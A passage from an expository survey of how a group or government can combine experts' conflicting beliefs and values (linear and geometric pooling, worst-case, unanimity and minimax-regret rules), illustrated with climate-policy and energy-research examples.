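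Neither test ranks a second version of the bet. Wilson now thinks there is a 90% chance that the pillow contains poison, and finding the poison would bring him a further benefit of $100. The bet loses $50 in total if the pillow is harmless and gains $100 if it isn't, so it is worth −$35 on Stiglitz's odds and $85 on Wilson's. The no-betting test doesn't rank the bet either, because Stiglitz gains only if the chance of poison is below 1/3 and Wilson gains only if it is above 1/3. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in such cases.

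Most policy disputes resemble the poisoned-pillow example more than the ordinary pillow example. Where the members disagree about whether a policy does any good overall, the belief-neutral test has the same gaps as the unanimity rule. The test is a special case of the theorem of Danan and colleagues, in which each member has one probability distribution and the group uses the whole convex hull of those distributions.

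### Pooling beliefs so that updates agree

A group that averages its members' probabilities, as the agreed-odds condition requires, generally can't follow Bayes' rule when new information arrives. Dietrich avoids this problem by requiring the group to respect fewer of its members' agreements. It must respect their shared indifference only when they assign the same probability to *every* event, so this requirement doesn't apply to the group with conflicting views about government advisers. Dietrich also requires that the group update by Bayes' rule when all its members learn something, and that small changes in their preferences never cause abrupt changes in the group's preferences.

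If the members' values stay fixed and there are at least three states, the group meets these requirements exactly when it takes a weighted sum of its members' utilities and pools their probabilities geometrically. With two states, linear pooling also qualifies.

Dietrich illustrates the result with another duel. The first man may be stronger, the second may be stronger, or the second may have a better weapon. The first man gives these states probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Both value winning at 1, but the first values dying at −5 and the second, who is reckless, values it at 0. They then learn that nobody has a better weapon.

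| Expected utility of the duel | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Second man | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Group with a linear pool | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Group with a geometric pool | −0.74 | 0.01 |

Both groups average the men's utilities with equal weight, and at first both overrule the men's wish to fight. Before the news, the linear group gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 to the two states that the news leaves possible. By Bayes' rule, it should now give the first man a 5/6 chance of winning and value the duel at 0.08. If it averages the men's updated opinions instead, it values the duel at −0.19 and refuses a duel that it had planned to allow. The geometric group gets 0.01 whether it updates its pooled opinion or pools the men's updated opinions.

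This consistency means giving up some agreements that seem worth keeping. With a geometric pool, the government can overrule experts who share its values and agree on the odds, as in the earlier example with moderate warming.

The result also depends on how the panel divides the possibilities. If the panel in that example treats severe and mild warming as one state, the geometric pool keeps moderate warming at 0.18, the probability that both experts give it. Separating severe from mild warming raises it to 0.5, with no new evidence. Dietrich replies that a fully rational group would work with one fixed and complete list of states, and that people's own probabilities also shift when they start to distinguish more possibilities. The dependence on the list still looks like a serious weakness for a real panel, because the chair may write the list.

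### A planner who distrusts every belief

Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, asks what happens if the planner suspects that all the members' beliefs are slightly wrong. A planner who relies on one distribution q scores a policy by

V(f) = min over p of [EUₚ(f) + λ · R(p, q)].

Here R(p, q) is the *relative entropy*, which measures how far p is from q. When λ is small, the planner takes even distant alternatives seriously. If the planner keeps several distributions, R is the distance to the nearest one.

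The common-taste condition lets this planner use any closed, convex set of distributions inside the convex hull. Mudekereza assumes the planner picks the set that gives the best available policy the highest score, and proves that the planner then adopts a single distribution from one member's belief set. Keeping more distributions can only lower the scores, and averaging distributions doesn't help.

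In the running example with λ = 5, a planner who adopts Expert 2's probability of 0.9 for severe warming gives Cut a score of about 7.5. If the planner instead uses the experts' average probability of 0.5, Cut and Wait score 2.8 each and the best policy is Hedge, at 4. The planner therefore prefers adopting one expert's opinion to averaging the two. Expert 1's opinion would do equally well, since Wait would then score about 7.5.

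Mudekereza interprets this as a conflict between guarding against error and combining opinions, but the rule for selecting beliefs seems at least as important. A planner who picks beliefs because they make the best policy look good is engaging in wishful thinking, and a minister could hardly defend choosing an adviser this way. Even a planner with no fear of error would pick either expert's opinion over the average, since the best policy is worth 9 on either opinion and only 5 on the average.

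Averaging becomes possible again under the full Pareto condition if the members have sufficiently different values and overlapping beliefs. In Mudekereza's example, each member considers every distribution within a certain distance of a favourite one. At exactly one distance, the members' sets have only a weighted average of their favourites in common, so the planner adopts that distribution.

### Agreement about the last decimal place

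Pivato and Tchouante want to settle values and beliefs separately, so they look for a condition that determines only how to combine values. The condition requires events on which almost everyone agrees, even if their other beliefs differ.

Suppose climate sensitivity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, has an unknown value s. Expert 1 thinks high values are more likely, with a probability density of 2s, and Expert 2 thinks low values are more likely, with a density of 2(1 − s). They disagree sharply about whether the first decimal digit of s is 0, but much less about later digits.

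| Chance that this digit is 0 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 19% |
| Second | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Third | 9.91% | 10.09% |

For later digits, both probabilities approach 10%. The same happens for any smooth enough density, much as people agree on a roulette wheel's odds without knowing how it works. Pivato and Tchouante call this *almost-objective uncertainty*. Their condition applies to pairs of policies whose outcomes depend on later and later digits. If every member eventually prefers one policy by a clear margin, the group must not eventually prefer the other by a clear margin.

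If all members rank some pair of lotteries the same way, this very weak condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The result covers members who maximise expected utility and, under some technical conditions, those who use the worst-case, α-maxmin or smooth rules. The members don't have to share an attitude to uncertainty, and the council doesn't need to know their exact beliefs. New evidence doesn't change which agreements count, whereas it does under the agreed-odds condition.

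Governments don't base climate policy on the tenth decimal place of a measurement. Pivato and Tchouante use such choices only to work out how the group should trade one member's interests against another's, and the group can then apply the answer to ordinary policies. But the condition would allow the group to give severe warming a probability of 0.1 even if every member gave it 0.9, so a council that adopts the condition still needs a separate rule for probabilities, such as linear pooling or the worst-case rule.

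## What the rules recommend in climate and energy policy

Economists applied these rules to climate policy in the 1990s, with very small panels. Woodward and Bishop (1997), in *How to Decide When Experts Disagree*, started from a 1972 result by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz that people with no basis for assigning probabilities should base their choices only on the best and worst possible outcomes. Woodward and Bishop argued that a government whose experts disagree widely is in much the same position, so it should look at the extremes of expert opinion instead of the midpoint.

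### Two experts in the DICE model

The idea was tested in DICE, Nordhaus's model of the world economy and the climate. *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (Manski 2026) describes the three main parts of such models: a set of equations that turns emissions into warming, a damage function that turns warming into economic loss, and a cost function that gives the price of cutting emissions. The economist then looks for the path of emissions with the lowest total cost over time.

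The exercise used two invented experts. According to Athanassoglou and Bosetti's *Setting Environmental Policy When Experts Disagree* (2014), one expected moderate damage, as in Nordhaus's standard scenario, and the other expected a catastrophe. Woodward and Bishop concluded that the government should use the worst-case rule and follow the emissions path that is best if the second expert is right, which meant cutting emissions aggressively from the start.

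A simplified version shows how this differs from maximising expected utility. Suppose the government can choose any abatement a from 0 to 5, at a cost of a². The moderate expert expects climate damage of 10 − 2a, and the pessimist expects 100 − 10a.

| Abatement | Total cost, moderate expert | Total cost, pessimist | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| 1 | 9 | 91 | 50 |
| 3 | 13 | 79 | 46 |
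| 5 | 25 | 75 | 50 |

The moderate expert would choose an abatement level of 1, the pessimist would choose 5, and a government that averages their probabilities equally would choose 3. The worst-case rule also picks 5. The pessimist expects a higher total cost at every level of abatement, so the moderate expert's figures never affect the result. In the running example, the same rule led to a compromise because Expert 1 was more pessimistic about Cut and Expert 2 was more pessimistic about Wait.

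The unanimity rule settles less. Both experts prefer 1 to anything lower, but they disagree about every pair of levels between 1 and 5.

Woodward and Bishop's case for early cuts became stronger when they allowed the government to learn later which expert was right. This is probably because a government can relax cuts that were too deep more easily than it can remove carbon dioxide from the air. Still, their panel had only two experts, so the exercise couldn't test whether a government should ignore the middle views on a real panel.

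Later work replaced the invented experts with published science and the strict minimum with softer rules. Millner separates broad scientific principles, such as the fact that carbon dioxide traps outgoing heat, from detailed empirical predictions, where aversion to ambiguity matters. In 2013 Millner, Simon Dietz and Heal put rival probability distributions for climate sensitivity into DICE and judged policies by the smooth rule. For the emissions policies they compared, greater ambiguity aversion raised the value of abatement, substantially in some plausible cases. The example from Bommier and colleagues showed that ambiguity aversion doesn't have to raise that value.

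*Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report* (2015) ranks several limits on total carbon emissions by different decision criteria, using the IPCC's estimates of costs, warming and damage. It finds that a government's attitude to uncertainty matters as much as its discount rate, which has received far more attention.

### When precaution is reasonable

Woodward and Bishop link their result to the precautionary principle, but a government also needs to know when to be so cautious. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), adapts an answer from John Rawls's theory of justice. It is reasonable to choose by the worst case if:

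- the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes;
- they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could turn out unacceptably badly.

A common objection is that precaution can forbid both action and inaction. Sharp emissions cuts could conceivably cause a depression, and the depression could cause a war. If the government counts that possibility, the worst case of acting is about as bad as the worst case of doing nothing, and the principle gives no guidance. Gardiner replies that the principle needs a further condition, that the government consider only realistic outcomes. For a panel, someone then has to decide which forecasts are credible enough to enter the belief set before anyone takes a minimum. The reply seems right, but much of the dispute then becomes about who belongs on the panel rather than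 about the rule.

Quiggin (2004), in *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, defends a form of precaution on different grounds, arguing that models' forecasts tend to be too optimistic because the models leave out relevant factors. If so, a government has some reason to be more cautious than its experts' models imply, even when the experts agree.

### The same beliefs with opposite advice

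In *Ambiguity and the economic rhetoric of climate change*, Chambers and Melkonyan (2017) apply three rules to one decision, using the same probabilities and utilities each time. In their model, warming over the next century either exceeds 5°C (the bad state) or does little harm (the good state). They put the chance of the bad state between 4% and 12%, based on the IPCC's 2013 report. Under business as usual, consumption after a hundred years is about 19 times today's in the good state and 15 times today's in the bad state, a loss of 22%. A climate-responsive path has the same cost today, but it reduces future consumption by 2% in the good state and raises it by 20% in the bad state.

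Suppose the government considers a small shift from business as usual towards the responsive path. At the middle level of risk aversion in the paper, a small percentage change in consumption c is worth that percentage divided by c. If p is the probability of the bad state, the shift is therefore worthwhile when

p × 0.20/14.99 > (1 − p) × 0.02/19.22,

that is, when p is above about 7.2%. The discount rate drops out because the gain and the loss would come at the same date. Over the paper's whole range of risk aversion, the threshold runs from 6.4% to 8.1%.

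The bad state is worse under business as usual, so the worst-case rule gives that state a probability of 12%, and the government acts. Under the unanimity rule, an expert who puts the probability at 4% objects to acting, so the government stays with business as usual. Chambers and Melkonyan also consider a government that maximises expected utility using a probability of 7.5%. It acts only if it is fairly averse to risk.

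Small changes to the responsive path can alter the advice. The table uses the middle level of risk aversion.

| Effect of the responsive path on consumption | Unanimity (4% must agree) | Expected utility at 7.5% | Worst case (12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2% in the good state, +20% in the bad | Stay | Act | Act |
| −2% in the good state, +15% in the bad | Stay | Stay | Act |
| −3% in the good state, +20% in the bad | Stay | Stay | Act |
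| −1% in the good state, +20% in the bad | Act | Act | Act |

"Act" here means taking a first step. A complete switch needs a higher probability, about 8.7% in the first row, because each further step protects against a smaller loss. A government at 7.5% would therefore switch only partly to the responsive path. The other two verdicts stay the same.

The rules' recommendations differ more as the experts disagree more. If the experts' probabilities ranged from 0 to 100%, they could not unanimously support any sacrifice in the good state, however small. The worst-case government would consider only the bad state. Chambers and Melkonyan compare its attitude to the "one-percent doctrine" attributed to former US vice president Dick Cheney, which treats even a small chance of catastrophe as a near certainty.

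The unanimity rule by itself leaves the two paths unranked, so it does not inherently favour doing nothing about the climate. Business as usual wins because Chambers and Melkonyan add Bewley's inertia assumption and treat business as usual as the status quo. If the government had already adopted the responsive path, the expert at 12% would block a return to business as usual, and the climate policy would stay in place under the same rule and with the same experts.

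The result also depends on the size of the loss in the bad state. One reviewer of the paper found a loss of 22% unbelievably low, since many scientists think warming of 5°C could end civilisation. Chambers and Melkonyan therefore calculated how large the loss would have to be to persuade the most optimistic expert. That expert gives the bad state a probability of 4%, so the loss would have to be at least 58%. If the probability were 1%, the loss would have to be about 90%.

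Gardiner's conditions give little support to the worst-case rule in this model. Even in the bad state, people a century from now consume 15 times as much as people do today, which is hardly an unacceptable outcome. They are that rich because the model assumes growth of 3% a year for a hundred years, and their wealth also explains why a government following the worst-case rule does so little. With the middle level of risk aversion and a discount rate of 2%, it would pay less than 0.01% extra today to replace a unit of investment in business as usual with one in the responsive path. The model clearly shows that the rules can disagree about the direction of policy, but it is a poor guide to how much a government should spend.

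### Fourteen experts on solar power

Athanassoglou and Bosetti used a survey from 2010 and 2011 in which sixteen leading European experts estimated what solar electricity would cost in 2030 under three research budgets. The European Union could keep spending about $165 million every five years, raise that by half, or double it. Two experts gave answers that violated the laws of probability, which left fourteen.

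Athanassoglou and Bosetti valued the forecasts using WITCH, a model that links energy, the economy and the climate. They estimated that solar electricity would bring the EU no benefit if it cost more than 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The benefit would be about $71 billion at 5 cents and about $190 billion at 2 cents. They then subtracted the cost of the research, which they set at four times the money spent because research funds have other valuable uses.

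They scored each budget by a weighted average of its worst and best cases, as in α-maxmin, but limited how far the weights on the experts could stray from equality. If expert i has weight wᵢ and there are n experts, the weights must satisfy

√(Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1/n)²) ≤ b.

At b = 0, every expert has the same weight. At the maximum b, about 0.96 for fourteen experts, one expert can have all the weight. At b = 0.25, no expert can have more than 31% of the weight, but any seven together can have up to 97%. The government can raise b step by step and see when its decision changes.

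| Research budget | Net benefit with equal weights | Worst case over all weights | Best case over all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $1.4 billion | −$3.7 billion | $22.7 billion |
| Raised by half | $7.8 billion | −$5.5 billion | $33.3 billion |
| Doubled | About $20 billion | −$7.4 billion | $70.9 billion |

Doubling the budget is the best choice for most combinations of b and caution. Even if the government allows every possible set of weights, it should double the budget unless the worst case gets more than about 93% of the weight in its score. Raising the budget by half is never the best choice, because the large benefits arrive only once solar power becomes cheap enough to compete, and that increase adds to the cost without making this likely enough.

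The pure worst-case rule over all fourteen experts picks the unchanged budget. For each budget, at least one expert thinks solar power will almost certainly stay too expensive, so the worst case is that the money spent on research is wasted. The same rule led to the most aggressive climate policy in DICE, but here it leads to the smallest research programme. A minister who appeals to precaution therefore has to say whether the aim is to avoid climate damage or wasted money.

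The plain unanimity rule would not have recommended doubling the budget. Three of the fourteen experts had very different expectations from the rest. When Athanassoglou and Bosetti applied their method to those three alone, raising the budget by half usually ranked first, and doubling it never did. At least one of the three must therefore rate doubling below another budget, which is enough to veto doubling.

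Limiting the weights makes such dissent less decisive, but it can hide a real choice between conflicting forecasts. In an example that Athanassoglou and Bosetti credit to a referee, one expert says the water in a container is freezing, another says it is boiling, and one of them must be right. If the government keeps the weights close to equal, it considers only forecasts in which the water is tepid. The experts' forecasts for solar power overlapped much more, and most experts thought doubling had a good chance of bringing the cost below 7.5 cents. The recommendation therefore looks fairly secure for the panel as a whole.

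The calculation leaves out benefits outside Europe and assumes that no government puts a price on carbon, so it probably underestimates the value of cheap solar power.

### Thirteen portfolios out of 243

Baker, Bosetti and Salo's *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis* applies unanimity to a whole research budget, using a test called *belief dominance*. One portfolio of investments dominates another if it is at least as good according to every source of beliefs and better according to at least one. A government can discard every dominated portfolio before it chooses a rule for choosing among the rest.

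The beliefs came from large expert surveys at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Harvard, and FEEM, an Italian research institute. They covered solar power, nuclear power, carbon capture, liquid biofuels and electricity from biomass. Each of these five technologies could receive low, medium or high research funding, which gives 3⁵ = 243 portfolios. Baker and colleagues assumed that the world would limit warming to about 2°C. For each portfolio and each survey, they added the cost of research, again multiplied by four, to the expected cost of meeting that target. They estimated the cost of meeting the target by running GCAM, a climate and energy model, on 1,000 possible combinations of technology costs and efficiencies.

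Only thirteen portfolios survived, and all of them include high funding for electricity from biomass and at least medium funding for nuclear power. If a government chooses a lower level of funding for biomass electricity, some surviving portfolio would be better according to at least one survey and no worse according to the others. Baker and colleagues recommend adopting these common elements first and then negotiating the rest.

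Unanimity eliminated 95% of the 243 portfolios but barely narrowed the range of budgets, so the surveys left a great deal to negotiate. The surviving portfolios cost between $47 million and $398 million a year, compared with $16 million to $417 million for the full set. The size of the budget depends mainly on whether nuclear research gets medium or high funding.

A further rule can pick one portfolio from the thirteen. The next table compares the equal average of the surveys, the worst-case rule and *minimax regret*. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy by one survey's figures. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret across the surveys is smallest. All three portfolios in the table have high funding for biomass electricity and medium funding for nuclear power. The last three columns give the expected total cost in trillions of dollars.

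| Rule | Solar, biofuels, carbon capture | Research per year | Harvard | FEEM | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | Low, medium, medium | $59 million | 21.8 | 24.4 | 15.2 |
| Minimax regret | Medium, high, medium | $78 million | 21.5 | 24.2 | 16.2 |
| Worst case | High, low, high | $239 million | 21.3 | 22.7 | 20.0 |

FEEM gives the highest cost for every surviving portfolio, so the worst-case rule picks the portfolio that is best by FEEM's figures, much as it picked the pessimist's preferred policy in DICE. Compared with the equal average's choice, this portfolio saves $1.7 trillion if FEEM's figures are right and costs $4.8 trillion more if Massachusetts's are. A point in its favour is that it is also the best by Harvard's figures, whereas the equal average picks a portfolio that is not the best by any survey's figures.

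Caution increases research spending here, although it reduced spending in the solar study. The difference comes from the fixed climate target. Society has to pay for cutting emissions whatever the technologies cost, so a pessimist sees more need for research that could lower that cost. In the solar study, nobody had to buy solar power if it stayed expensive, so the pessimist saw research as a waste.

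### A list or a single recommendation

Five of the thirteen surviving portfolios deserve less attention than the others, because none of the five came first under any of the thousands of survey weightings that Baker and colleagues tried. Like Hedge in the running example, these five pass the maximality test but would fail Levi's stricter test, which would leave the government with eight portfolios.

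Even so, one of the five ranks among the top three portfolios under almost as many weightings as the equal-average choice does. A government that can't agree on weights may reasonably want an option that is rarely best but usually close. It would not have found this one by asking only for the best portfolio under each weighting.

A list also lets officials consider concerns that the model omits. A country that objects to nuclear waste, or to growing fuel on farmland, could take that into account when choosing from the list. But officials can also pick a portfolio for reasons they would prefer not to state, and the survey results will seem to support their choice. A single recommendation based on an announced rule is easier to check. In this case, though, the choice between three defensible rules moves the budget from $59 million to $239 million, so the government should explain its rule as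 carefully as its data. The list would help, because anyone could see which alternatives the experts had left open.

The common elements are less secure than they look. Baker and colleagues first merged the many experts in each project into one distribution, so the agreement is between three averages, and a dissenter within a project has no veto. Biomass electricity is one of the two points on which the surveys agree, but Harvard's figures didn't separate it from biofuels, so Baker and colleagues had to assume that investment was split evenly between the two.

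The common elements stay in every surviving portfolio if a government later dismisses one of its sources or narrows its range of beliefs, but they may disappear if it adds a source. Baker and colleagues note that a different energy model would probably rank the portfolios differently, and that their method could treat each rival model as a further source of beliefs. Including rival models in this way would be worthwhile before committing money to the common elements, since their main attraction is supposed to be that everyone accepts them.

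### Rival reports in 2025

Two 2025 reports from the United States, both described by Manski, show how much depends on the choice of experts. In July the Department of Energy published one by five scientists known for rejecting mainstream conclusions about climate policy. They accepted that the world is warming but argued that the economic damage might be smaller than commonly believed, and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. In September the National Academies published one by sixteen researchers, who concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases had become even stronger. They cited none of the five scientists' research.

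Each group was unanimous about its own report, but a government can't learn much from either agreement about expert opinion as a whole. Manski accuses the Department of Energy of mixing science with advocacy by appointing only contrarian authors, and criticises the Academies for ignoring the other side's arguments. Both reports discuss policy mostly in words, without measuring the gains and losses from each option, so nobody could apply any of the rules to them directly.

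Manski favours minimax regret over averaging across models. Climate scientists often give every model equal weight, which is known as "model democracy", but he finds no compelling reason for this. He also considers the worst-case rule too conservative. With Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio, he applied minimax regret to rival climate models in 2021, and in 2022 to rival discount rates as well. The rule needs no weights, and it respects unanimity because a policy that every expert prefers has a lower regret for every expert.

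The weakness of minimax regret is that the choice between two policies can depend on a third. If only Cut and Hedge are available in the running example, Cut's largest regret is 3, from Expert 1, and Hedge's is 5, from Expert 2, so the government chooses Cut. Expert 1 expects 9 from Wait, so if Wait becomes available, Cut's largest regret rises to 8. Hedge's stays at 5, and the government switches to Hedge, even though it rejects Wait. A minister could exploit this by listing a policy that nobody intends to adopt.

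Suppose a third expert joins the panel in the simplified abatement example and expects no climate damage at all, a more sceptical view than that of the Department of Energy's authors. This expert would choose an abatement level of 0.

| Rule | Abatement with the original two experts | Abatement after the sceptic joins |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Anything from 1 to 5 | Anything from 0 to 5 |
| Equal average | 3 | 2 |
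| Minimax regret | 3 | 2.5 |
| Worst case | 5 | 5 |

Unanimity can no longer rule out doing nothing, but each of the other three rules still recommends substantial abatement. Using a more detailed economic model, van der Ploeg and Rezai likewise found in 2017 that pricing carbon remains the robust choice when the government treats climate denial as one possible view among several. A government can therefore act without proving the sceptic wrong, as long as the rule it uses doesn't give the sceptic a veto.
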